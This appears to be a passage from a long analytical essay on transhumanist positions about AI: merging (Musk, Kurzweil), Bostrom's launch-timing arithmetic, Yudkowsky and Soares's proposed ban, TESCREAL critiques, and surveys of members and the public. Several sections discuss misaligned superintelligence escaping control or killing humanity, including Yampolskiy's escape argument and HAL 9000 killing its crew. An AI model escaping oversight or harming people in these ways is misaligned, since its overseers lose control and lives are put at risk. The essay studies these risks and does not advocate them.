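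It is unclear why a much faster mind would listen to a person, even one who spoke quickly. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk suggests that humans could be a "source of will". He points out that the cortex, which thinks and plans, is much more intelligent than the limbic system, which produces our basic drives. Yet the cortex spends most of its effort satisfying those drives, such as the drives for food and sex. Phones and computers already add a third layer that serves the other two, and AI might do the same.

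This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that whichever part does most of the thinking must be in charge. But the comparison leaves out why the cortex serves the limbic system. Both grew from the same genes, and if one dies, so does the other. A company would make the machine layer and could change it overnight, and the layer might keep running after its user died.

Suppose that Nora, the volunteer from the earlier cases, has such a layer and must choose from 1,024 options. Picking one takes ten yes-or-no choices, each of which halves the list. If the machine reduces the list to two and she picks one, it has made nine of the ten choices. That may be fine, since a good secretary does something similar, and if the machine removed only options she would have rejected, it has just saved her work. If it used some other standard, it has steered her, though she still feels that she made the decision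 herself.

A faster connection wouldn't help Nora much. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that human thought and behaviour run at about 10 bits per second, however much information the senses take in. In their view, Musk's brain would use his implant at about that speed, so a telephone would work just as well. If they are right, Nora is limited by how fast she can think, and connecting her brain to a computer wouldn't change that.

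Kurzweil could answer that the machine layer would be part of Nora, so its choices would be hers. Even if she remained the same person, this works only if the layer acts on values that she holds or would endorse, and if nobody else can alter those values. Getting a machine to do that is the alignment problem, so people who merge with an AI still need it to be aligned. Merging makes alignment more important, because a misaligned AI would be inside their heads.

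Merging may also come too late. Musk told *The Economist* in July 2026 that AI would probably exceed the combined intelligence of all humans within about five years, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us*. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that he announced on 22 November that superintelligence had already arrived, and that the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions. Even if LeCun is right, the implants are far behind. When Musk spoke to Fridman, two people had implants, and he thought they would reach a million bits per second in perhaps five years.

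### Musk and the bootloader

Musk used Altman's bootloader metaphor three years before Altman did. In August 2014 he tweeted that he hoped we were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recalls. By early 2026, The News International's *Elon Musk* (2026) had him saying that this is just what humans are. In an October 2026 post, he treated the role he had feared in 2014 as an achievement, calling the propagation of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

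Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life on Earth* (2026) read the post as successionism, in which AI "tramples us all" on its way to the stars. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had similarly concluded in February, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026), that Musk no longer seemed very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. But Musk's post doesn't mention what happens to people. Mowshowitz also warns that Musk often says things that are false, so one sentence from him is weak evidence.

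His later interviews suggest the opposite, at least about survival. In October 2026 he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that humans could not keep final control over machines that think so much faster. Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation, reports that he expects superintelligence to treat us as we treat chimpanzees in a reserve, watching from a distance. On 1 December he told the journalist Liel Leibovitz that humanity should not leave the stage. He argued that nobody knows how robust digital minds will be, whereas humans are well adapted to Earth, so we should remain as a last safeguard. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026) reports the same argument. In Huxiu's translation, Musk also recalls asking Page which team he was on, which is almost exactly Williams's question.

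The metaphor fits this better than Musk's critics allow, because a computer keeps its bootloader and needs it again at every restart. But a possible restart is a weak reason to keep humans, because it no longer applies once the machines prove reliable, and a few million people could restart civilisation about as well as eight billion. In Musk's own preferred future, from Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, powerful AIs instead look after people because they care about them.

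Musk therefore needs alignment as much as anyone, and he proposes to achieve it by making AI curious and truthful. He argues that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would find human civilisation interesting and preserve it. He also thinks that training a model to accept contradictory claims could drive it mad, like HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills its crew to reconcile two conflicting orders. Truthfulness is a sensible aim, but curiosity is poor protection, since a biologist fascinated by frogs may keep a few in a tank and dissect others. In the December interview, Musk mentioned another goal, maximising the freedom of action of all humans, which he had heard at a conference years before. That would be much closer to humanism, but nobody knows how to build an AI that does it.

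### Bostrom on when to launch

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that made alignment famous, Bostrom compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb, and argued that an AI could be highly intelligent and still pursue a goal that leaves no room for us. But he never wanted humanity to give up on such AI permanently. In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, he said it would be tragic if we never developed it.

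His new working paper puts that side first. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) calls it "a striking evolution in his thinking". In Bostrom (2026), *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he denies that building superintelligence is like Russian roulette. He compares it to heart surgery, which may kill the patient at once, though without it he will die fairly soon anyway. About 170,000 people die every day. An aligned superintelligence might cure ageing and leave everyone with the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average, compared with about 40 now. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, then launching raises the life expectancy of people now alive when

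(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only twenty years to the forty that people have left, the same calculation would put the highest acceptable risk at 33 per cent. The calculation also treats a life of 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as good as one of 40. By this measure, healthy people of thirty should take a pill that killed 96 in every 100 users and gave the rest 1,400 years, but few would. To allow for this, Bostrom tries a version in which each extra year is worth less than the one before. With the figure he takes from health economics, the simple calculation still gives a limit of about 93 per cent. Someone who would refuse the pill at a much lower risk of death must value the years she already expects far more than he assumes.

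Besides launching AI now or never, developers could delay it to give researchers time to make it safer. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay would mean about 62 million deaths, or roughly 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. Suppose a launch today has a 20 per cent chance of killing everybody. If we count only the deaths of people now alive, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by more than about 0.6 percentage points. (The figure is a little under 0.75 because a fifth of those who die during the year would have died in a failed launch anyway.) If the initial risk is only 2 per cent, a year's delay has to remove over a third of it to be worthwhile.

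Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the first capable system exists, since researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore recommends building it quickly and pausing before full deployment, usually for months or a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

One of his simplifications makes waiting look worse than it is. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he gives everyone the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. That would mean about 200 million deaths a year, three times the real number. The difference matters less over forty years, because the young grow old, but the pauses he recommends are short. Suppose again that the risk is 20 per cent and that each year's research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. On his death rate, 97.5 per cent of people survive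 a one-year wait and then have an 82 per cent chance of surviving the launch. Their overall chance is 80 per cent, no better than if the launch had happened at once. On the real death rate it is over 81 per cent, and waiting longer keeps improving the odds for most of a decade.

All of this counts only people who are already alive. If future people count too, the answer changes. If a hundred trillion people could live after us, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save a hundred million lives on average, more than the number of people who die in a year. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

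The 2003 argument puts safety far ahead of speed, while the new calculation would let us accept a 90 per cent chance of extinction, so a person can't hold both as final verdicts. Bostrom avoids the inconsistency by presenting the new paper as a partial analysis. In the preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he set the existential-risk side aside for later work, "which might never get done", and that other factors would bear on what is best overall. But a transhumanist who wants to know whether to hurry gets two answers from him and no way to combine them. The person-affecting view, used elsewhere to oppose replacing living people with happier successors, is used here to justify letting living people stake the whole human future on a chance of longer lives for themselves.

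The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström admires Bostrom but calls the paper an argument for accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Consent is also a problem. A heart patient decides on his own operation, but here a few companies would be deciding for eight billion people, many of whom would refuse. Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ. An eighty-year-old woman has little to lose and may die during any pause, while her eight-year-old granddaughter has time to wait. He could add that a pause would also be imposed on people who never agreed to it, such as the grandmother. Transhumanists who value individual choice can't satisfy both her and her granddaughter.

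### Yudkowsky and Soares on stopping

Yudkowsky used to want superintelligence as soon as possible. In *Staring into the Singularity*, which he first wrote as a teenager in 1996, he saw superintelligence as the quickest way to end disease, poverty and death, and the institute he co-founded in 2000 set out to build it. He assumed that a mind clever enough to work out what was right would also do it. He gave up that assumption within a few years, and most of his later work follows from this change of mind.

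In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of the same institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Engineers grow modern AI systems by training them and don't choose what the systems end up wanting.
2. Training produces wants that differ from its target. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food, and we invented sweeteners with no energy in them.
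3. A superintelligence with such wants would have uses for the planet that don't include us, and we would lose any fight with it.
4. The first attempt has to succeed, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure.
5. So nobody should build one with anything like present methods.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom reads them as proposing a treaty with no end date but still hoping for superintelligence eventually, after genetically engineered "supergeniuses" have helped the world prepare. So Yudkowsky is still a transhumanist, but he now wants to enhance people before building superintelligent machines, which would have to inherit our values.

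A child conceived next year would be about twenty-five before she could join that team, and the team would need time to work. Suppose the ban lasts fifty years. The table uses Bostrom's own simple model, including his high death rate, to show how many more years, on average, a person alive today could expect to live.

| Risk if launched now | Risk after fifty years | Launch now | Wait fifty years | Never launch |
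|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 14 | 390 | 40 |
| 50% | 10% | 700 | 390 | 40 |
| 10% | 1% | 1,260 | 426 | 40 |

Yudkowsky and Soares think that disaster is almost certain, which puts them in the first row, where waiting is far better even for people who care only about the living. Bostrom allows for this and recommends long delays, or no launch at all, when the risk is extreme. If fifty years of work brought the risk down to 10 per cent, waiting would be better whenever the present risk was above about 72 per cent. Much of the disagreement is therefore a factual one about how dangerous AI is. The rest concerns future people and the people who would die during the ban, who in this model make up 71 per cent of those now alive.

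The plan has two other weaknesses. Persson and Savulescu's warning applies to it, because a world with more geniuses has more people who could secretly build what the treaty forbids. Someone would also have to enforce the ban. In *Time* magazine in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that real limits on AI would require a degree of surveillance and coercion that no government has yet attempted. It expects humanity to take the risk, and hopes that merging with machines will let us keep some control. For transhumanists with libertarian roots, enforcing a ban would mean a harsh trade-off between liberty and safety, far larger than the one over home-made viruses.

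### What the organisations have said

The movement's organisations have mostly avoided choosing between merging with AI, aligning it and stopping it. The Humanity+ Declaration supports both the reduction of existential risk and the well-being of artificial minds, so all three groups could cite it. Members disagree, though. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has chaired Humanity+, opposed the 2023 calls to pause AI development.

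The French association AFT-Technoprog belongs to the left wing of the transhumanist movement. Its 2014 conference in Paris produced the Technoprogressive Declaration, which says that human emancipation needs both technological progress and democracy. By that standard, the worst thing about the current AI race is that a handful of companies are deciding for everyone, whether the result is merging with AI, aligning it or losing control of it.

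The US Transhumanist Party has three core ideals: longer lives, a culture based on reason and science, and the reduction of "existential risks to the human species". The third ideal protects humans more than Bostrom's definition of existential risk does, because it names our species. But the Party's Transhumanist Bill of Rights also gives rights to digital intelligences, and neither text has a rule for cases where their interests conflict with human survival.

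### TESCREAL, and whether merging is extinction

Some critics think the differences between these groups hardly matter. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru treat transhumanism as one of seven related ideologies. The others are extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, and their initials together spell TESCREAL. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven share founders and donors, that they draw on twentieth-century eugenics, and that their promise of a posthuman utopia drives the race to build powerful AI.

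Hughes and Eli Sennesh had already replied to the idea of a TESCREAL bundle in 2023, when Torres and Gebru were beginning to use the term. They compared it to a conspiracy theory and complained that it ignored a long tradition of left-wing futurism. The bundle also includes people who are trying to stop one another. Altman runs a company that Yudkowsky would like governments to close, and Häggström is alarmed by Bostrom. Still, Gebru and Torres are right that most of these people, including Yudkowsky, want some kind of posthuman future. The term describes their distant hopes accurately but is misleading about what they want done this decade, which is what decides whether a particular machine gets built.

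The eugenics charge is partly historical, and in Huxley's case it is clearly true. An idea's origins don't show that it is wrong. A plan to breed supergeniuses invites comparison with eugenics, but parents volunteering is very different from a state deciding who may have children.

Torres also argues that those who want to merge with AI are no better than the successionists. According to Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, the outcome Altman considers good would "result in the extinction of our species", because the merged beings would no longer be human. Taken literally, this could be true. If everyone merged, and the resulting beings differed from us as much as we differ from *Homo erectus*, biologists might well say *Homo sapiens* was extinct.

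But biologists have a separate word, pseudoextinction, for a species that disappears by changing into another. Nobody need die in such a case. If every adult freely chose an implant and lived happily for centuries, a critic who used the same word for that as for a massacre would be treating voluntary change as death. Torres's claim is stronger in three cases. The merged person might be somebody else. People might merge only to keep their jobs, like the candidates who all took the same drug. Or some might refuse, and then have to live beside beings who had no use for them. A transhumanist who says that merging saves humanity has to rule out all three, and Altman's post doesn't discuss any of them.

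The positions also differ in what they would save first, as the table shows.

| Position | Survival of the species | Survival of individuals | Survival of human values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: merge | Only if "human" covers what we turn into | Yes, if the merged person is still the same person | People bring their values with them, unless the machine part changes them |
| Altman in 2017: merge or fade away | Uncertain | Yes, for those who merge | He hopes for one team whose members care about each other |
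| Musk in late 2026: build AI and keep humans as a safeguard | Yes, but not in control | He puts the chance that AI contributes to extinction at 10 to 20 per cent | He wants AI to learn truthfulness, curiosity and respect for freedom |
| Thiel | Yes, after hesitating | The main aim, through immortal bodies | He didn't say in that exchange |
| Bostrom in 2026: align, with a short pause | At risk, and left for a later analysis | The main aim, with about 1,400 more years each | Depends on alignment |
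| Yudkowsky and Soares: stop, and enhance people first | Comes first | Many people now alive would die during a long ban | Essential, because successors must inherit them |
| US Transhumanist Party | A core ideal | A core ideal, through longer lives | It names reason, science and secular values |

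## What surveys and experiments find

Surveys of members show what ordinary transhumanists think, and polls and experiments show how far other people share their values.

### What members of the movement believe

More than 1,100 members of the World Transhumanist Association answered its surveys of 2004 and 2005. Hughes, then the association's executive director, picked the ten questions on which members agreed most, so that people could use them to find out whether they were transhumanists. Seven are below in shortened form, with the 2005 results from *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (Hughes, 2007).

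| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Do people have a right to use technology to extend their capacities and their control over their lives? | 95% |
| Do we have a better chance of benefiting from new technology if we embrace it than if we try to ban it? | 94% |
| Do you expect progress to come from human accomplishment rather than from God? | 93% |
| Would it be good if people could become many times more intelligent? | 92% |
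| Does your ethical code advocate the well-being of all sentient beings, including artificial ones? | 81% |
| Would it be good if people could live for hundreds of years or longer? | 80% |
| Would you consider uploading your mind if it was the only way to continue as a conscious person? | 78% |

Only 7, 8 and 19 per cent of members did not say yes to the questions about human accomplishment, greater intelligence and the well-being of sentient beings respectively, so at least 66 per cent must have said yes to all three. Most members therefore combined a humanist belief in human effort with a wish for far greater intelligence and a concern for artificial minds. These views are compatible. Hughes did not ask in any of his ten questions whether members would welcome our replacement, so his survey could not reveal the central contradiction. His method also hides disagreement, because his list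 excluded any question that divided members.

Members answered the uploading question on the assumption that they would continue as conscious persons, so even someone who thinks an upload would be a different person could say yes. In 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers asked other philosophers whether a person would survive mind uploading. About 27 per cent leaned towards survival and 54 per cent towards death. Because the questions were different, the two results don't show that transhumanists and philosophers disagree.

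Members were much less united about politics. In *Politics of the WTA* (Hughes, 2006), an email to the extropians' mailing list, Hughes defended the association against the charge that it was socialist. About 22 per cent of members in 2005 called themselves libertarians or something similar. Around 38 per cent were on the left, counting everyone from American liberals to communists, and 2 per cent were conservatives. The figures for 2003 were almost the same. The dispute over markets and regulation therefore divided ordinary members as well as their leaders, and neither side had a majority.

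About a quarter of members were religious or spiritual in some sense, and 62 per cent were secular. Only 9 per cent chose "secular humanist" as the best description of their views, but most of the others in the secular group called themselves atheists or agnostics, which doesn't rule out humanist ethics. Religious transhumanists also have their own groups. At the end of 2010, the Mormon Transhumanist Association (2011) had 120 members, of whom 77 per cent were theists and 51 per cent were progressive on cultural questions.

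A later survey, which the association reported in January 2008, bears more directly on replacement. Only 46 per cent of respondents believed that "humans and posthumans will be able to coexist in one society and polity". Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, a critical post for the Center for Genetics and Society, inferred that most members expected serious conflict between enhanced and unenhanced people. The figure doesn't establish this, because some of the other 54 per cent may have been unsure and others may have expected two peaceful societies living apart. But the result does support Torres's doubt that coexistence would last, since many more respondents should have agreed with the statement if most transhumanists had been confident that it would.

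Reynolds also complained that almost a third of respondents predicted an "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040" and yet promoted the technologies that would cause it. "Cataclysmic" usually implies disaster, but some members may have taken it to mean only "huge". Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, reports a survey that asked IEET's audience about nearly the same statement, with 2050 as the date. Among people who supported singularitarianism, the belief in a coming sudden leap in intelligence, 52 per cent agreed, compared with 31 per cent of the rest. Hughes was unsure what the supporters had in mind. He also found that a third of the transhumanists were hostile or indifferent to singularitarianism.

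In the most detailed later survey, funded by the Terasem Movement, a transhumanist organisation, 818 people answered 49 questions in July 2012. A few well-connected futurists advertised it to their followers on social media, so the respondents were volunteers and not a random sample (Pellissier, 2012, *Transhumanists*). Ninety per cent were men, and nearly half were in their twenties. Brain enhancement was a top ambition for 85 per cent, immortality for 72 per cent and an end to social inequity for 61 per cent. As their main reasons for wanting immortality, 53 per cent chose curiosity and 25 per cent chose more pleasure, which fits Bostrom's emphasis on exploring new ways of living. Fewer than 4 per cent predicted human extinction within a century.

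Brent Allsop, who read these results, called them "a very powerful expert consensus" about what is morally right, and concluded that everyone should be completely open in everything they do. But only 23 per cent of respondents had chosen complete transparency, and even a unanimous vote for it would have shown only that transhumanists like openness, not that openness is morally right.

### How many AI developers would accept replacement

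People who argue about successionism sometimes say that 5 to 10 per cent of AI developers would accept humanity's replacement by AI. A reader used this figure, without giving a source, in a comment on Scott Alexander's blog post *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024).

The most likely source of the figure is a social media post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. He recalled that more than 5 per cent of the AI professionals he had talked to about extinction had argued that it would be morally acceptable, and about another 5 per cent that it would be good. If so, the figure is one man's impression of his own conversations. Critch works on extinction risk, so he probably met an unusual number of people with strong opinions about it. Chance could also have skewed the figure. If three people out of forty had told him this, the share would be 7.5 per cent, but the true share among all such people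 could easily be 2 or 20 per cent.

Other reports are just as informal. Lanier thinks that few people hold successionist views, but Landymore reports that he told Price some AI researchers regard a preference for people over AI as a "reprehensible mind virus". Qureshi summarises a podcast interview with a writer who had long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at leading laboratories and found that a "smaller group" of them were indifferent to a future run by AIs, or even preferred it. Three observers have noticed the same minority, which is decent evidence that it exists, but none of them drew a random sample.

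In 2022, the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how likely various long-run outcomes of AI were, and the median answer for "extremely bad" was 5 per cent. As AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* points out, this means that the researcher in the middle of the range gave such an outcome a 5 per cent chance. It doesn't mean that 5 per cent of researchers expected it or would accept it. On average, researchers gave a 31 per cent chance to outcomes that were bad or extremely bad.

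Researchers' beliefs about machine consciousness also affect how they might judge a successor. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed 254 AI researchers, 67 per cent of whom thought that sentient AI systems capable of suffering might one day exist. Accepting that possibility is a reason to take an AI's interests seriously, but it does not imply preferring them to ours. An anonymous survey of a random sample of laboratory staff could easily measure both views, and would provide better evidence than anecdotes.

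### Where speakers on AI risk disagree

If most developers don't want AI to replace us, their disagreements with people who fear it may not be about values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tested this with transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. They used several language models to break down what guests said about AI into conclusions and premises, and sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones. The conclusions were incompatible in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs.

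The models could identify where the two arguments differed in nearly all of these pairs. A disagreement counted as a root if it would have remained no matter which other disagreement was settled. The table compares the types of root disagreement with the types of premise the speakers used.

| Type | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
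| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI can be controlled. LeCun thinks that AI will improve gradually and that good AI systems can contain bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks that a self-modifying system will escape control and that nobody will get a second chance. Koçak and colleagues describe the wider debate as one between design and emergence. Optimists see AI as something engineers design, with only the drives they give it, while pessimists see it as something that will develop abilities and fail in ways its makers don't foresee.

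Values mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where they accounted for about a third of disagreements. One guest cited evidence that chatbots reduce loneliness. Another didn't dispute the evidence, but preferred human company for its own sake. A humanist who rejected an admirable machine successor would be making a similar objection. The sample of arguments about companions was small, though, so the difference from the other debates could be due to chance.

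The result on existential risk fits the dispute between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which is largely about how dangerous AI is. It is much weaker evidence about the dispute between Musk and Page, because Koçak and colleagues sorted conclusions only into optimistic, neutral and pessimistic. A guest who expected AI to replace us and was glad about it might have counted as an optimist. Speakers also left about two-fifths of their values unstated, so the models had to infer them. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which is reassuring about the extraction, but podcast guests are still a poor sample of other people.

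### What the public wants

Pollsters have asked people about the technologies that transhumanists want, though most people in other countries and professions have never heard of successionism. In 2019 and 2020 the Pew Research Center surveyed 20 countries and territories about editing a baby's genes. In the median country, 70 per cent thought it appropriate to treat a serious disease present at birth, and 14 per cent thought it appropriate to make the baby more intelligent. India was an exception, with 64 per cent saying that editing for intelligence was appropriate.

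In November 2021, Pew asked 10,260 American adults about computer chips in the brain that would let healthy people process information much faster and more accurately. Only 13 per cent thought that widespread use would be good for society, while 56 per cent thought it would be bad. For gene editing to greatly reduce a baby's risk of serious disease, 30 per cent thought widespread use would be good for society, 30 per cent thought it would be bad, and most of the rest were unsure. But 48 per cent said they would want it for their own baby. Some of them may have expected to use it because others would, like the job candidates who take a drug because their rivals do.

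The American poll took place before Neuralink had put an implant in anyone, so opinion may have changed since. But 92 per cent of transhumanists wanted much greater intelligence, while 13 per cent of Americans liked the idea of faster brains, and that gap is too large to explain by wording alone. The public seems to share the movement's wish to defeat disease but not its wish to exceed the normal human range. Many transhumanists think this distinction between treatment and enhancement has no moral importance.

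Opposition to superintelligence is stronger still. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults. About 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI at all, or not until it is provably safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent wanted developers to go as fast as possible. That 64 per cent includes both people who would accept superintelligence on strict conditions, as Bostrom does, and people who would always reject it, so it doesn't show how many object to the goal itself.

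The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to the moral standing of animals and AI, surveyed about 3,500 Americans in total in 2021 and 2023. Some 71 per cent agreed that sentient AIs would deserve respectful treatment, and 38 per cent supported legal rights for them. But 69 per cent supported a ban on sentient AI, and 63 per cent a ban on AI smarter than humans. These views can be consistent, just as a couple may decide not to have a child they couldn't look after because they take a parent's duties seriously. The public may partly accept article 7 of the Transhumanist Declaration, on the well-being of all sentience, and still reject the future that transhumanists hope to build on it.

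### How bad people think extinction would be

Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the step from peace to near-extinction was the greater loss. He thought the step from near-extinction to extinction was far greater, because it would also prevent the existence of everyone who might have lived later. Much of the concern about existential risk in Bostrom's writing depends on that judgement.

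In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested a version of the thought experiment in which the lesser catastrophe killed 80 per cent of humanity. Their 2,507 participants were members of the public in Britain and the United States and British students. Nearly everyone ranked extinction worst, but fewer than a quarter of the Americans given the basic version thought the difference between 80 per cent dying and everyone dying was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying. Most people seemed to be thinking about the deaths rather than the lost future.

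Changing the scenario altered the answers a great deal. When the victims were zebras instead of humans, a little under half of respondents thought extinction was uniquely bad, and about the same share did when the catastrophe made people infertile without killing anybody. The share also rose when the researchers pointed out that survivors would recover and humanity would have a long future. When they described that future as far better than today in every way, with no wars or crime and much less suffering, about three-quarters of respondents thought extinction was uniquely bad.

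Transhumanists can take some encouragement from this, because most people agree with Parfit that losing a wonderful future would be enormously bad once they have one in mind. But the researchers described a human future, so we don't know whether respondents would be comforted if all humans died and machines enjoyed the utopia instead, which is the case that Bostrom's definition of existential risk fails to exclude.

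The infertility version is also relevant to replacement through falling births. Because nobody is killed in it, people paid more attention to the loss of humanity itself, and many minded it. Transhumanists who object only to involuntary death may therefore be leaving out something many people care about. This doesn't prove that the loss matters in its own right, but it leaves more to explain for anyone who denies this, because they can't attribute the objection to billions of deaths.

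### Which changes people see as a loss of self

Ordinary people seem to give moral character more weight in judging identity than memory and the brain, which philosophers usually concentrate on. In *The Essential Moral Self*, a series of five experiments from 2014, the psychologists Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols told participants about people who had changed. In one experiment, a patient had a brain transplant and afterwards lost his ability to recognise objects, his memories, his desires or his moral conscience. In another, a pill permanently altered a single trait. Participants thought the person had changed most when the change was to moral traits such as honesty, kindness or cruelty.

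The same pair found a similar result outside the laboratory a year later. They asked 248 relatives of people with degenerative brain diseases how much the patient still seemed like the same person. Changes in moral character predicted a sense of lost identity much better than memory loss did. If this holds for enhancement, Nora's family would mind a faster memory much less than the loss of her conscience, even if the memory change took her further from an ordinary human brain.

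But people judge moral improvement and moral decline differently. In a 2015 study, the philosopher Kevin Tobia described a man whose character changed after an accident, and varied whether he became crueller or kinder. Participants were more likely to say he was no longer the same person when he became crueller. If they were judging only by how much of the pattern had survived, the direction of the change should have made no difference. Their judgments about identity appear to depend partly on their views about what is good. People who admired a posthuman Nora might therefore be more likely to see her as the same person than people who didn't.

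Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argued in 2018 that participants who say someone "isn't the same person" usually mean that he has changed greatly, not that he has ceased to exist. A woman can say that her husband isn't the man she married without thinking that he has died. So the experiments are weak evidence about which changes people think would kill them, although they are good evidence about which changes people would grieve over. They also can't settle what identity consists in.

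Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin found a related pattern in people's willingness to enhance themselves. In four studies reported in 2008, they asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to improve various traits. Participants were much more reluctant to improve traits they thought fundamental to who they were, such as ease in company, than less fundamental ones such as memory. Persson and Savulescu's programme would aim at altruism and the sense of justice, which are close to the traits that Strohminger and Nichols found most central. Moral enhancement, which its defenders consider the most urgent kind, may therefore be the kind people least want for themselves.

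The reluctance disappeared when an advertisement presented a drug as enabling users to be who they really were, instead of making them more than that. Participants then became as interested in changing a fundamental trait as a less fundamental one. They may have understood the product better, or the slogan may just have flattered them. Either way, polls could show very different levels of public support for transhumanism depending on whether they ask people if they want to "transcend" themselves or "fulfil their potential", two ideas that Huxley used in the same essay.

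Studies of mind uploading suggest that reactions also depend on temperament and reading habits. In four studies published in 2018, Michael Laakasuo and colleagues asked nearly a thousand people to judge a scientist who transferred a mind out of a human brain. Participants who knew a lot of science fiction were more approving, while those who cared strongly about purity or were easily disgusted by sexual matters were more likely to condemn him. People who feared death and disapproved of suicide tended to approve, which suggests they saw uploading as a way to stay alive rather than a way to die. In a 2021 follow-up with 1,007 participants, people who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others, were also more approving.

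Linking people's views on uploading to manipulativeness or disgust doesn't show whether those views are correct. A manipulative person can be right about whether a computer could be conscious, and someone who finds uploading disgusting may also have a sound objection, which is that the original patient dies. The studies suggest that approval will change as the idea becomes familiar, whether or not the arguments for it improve.

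### Asking people about replacement

The polls on superintelligence mostly concern whether companies should build it, and the experiments on extinction mostly concern disasters, so neither measures what people would think of a good successor. Alexander's post shows why the wording of such a question would matter. In his optimistic story, AIs with recognisable hopes live beside humans for a while, some people merge with them, and the resulting civilisation remembers us fondly as it spreads through the galaxy. In his pessimistic story, an unconscious machine kills everybody and turns everything into paperclips. He says he could side with either Page or Musk, depending on which story he had in mind.

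A poll that asked only whether AI should replace humanity would therefore combine answers to different questions. A useful experiment would give different groups different scenarios, varying whether the AIs are conscious, whether they care about anything we value, and whether humans are killed or have fewer children. Alexander says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that didn't want to replace us by force. The infertility result suggests that many people would still object in that case, but the respondents were judging a catastrophe that nobody had chosen and that left no successor.
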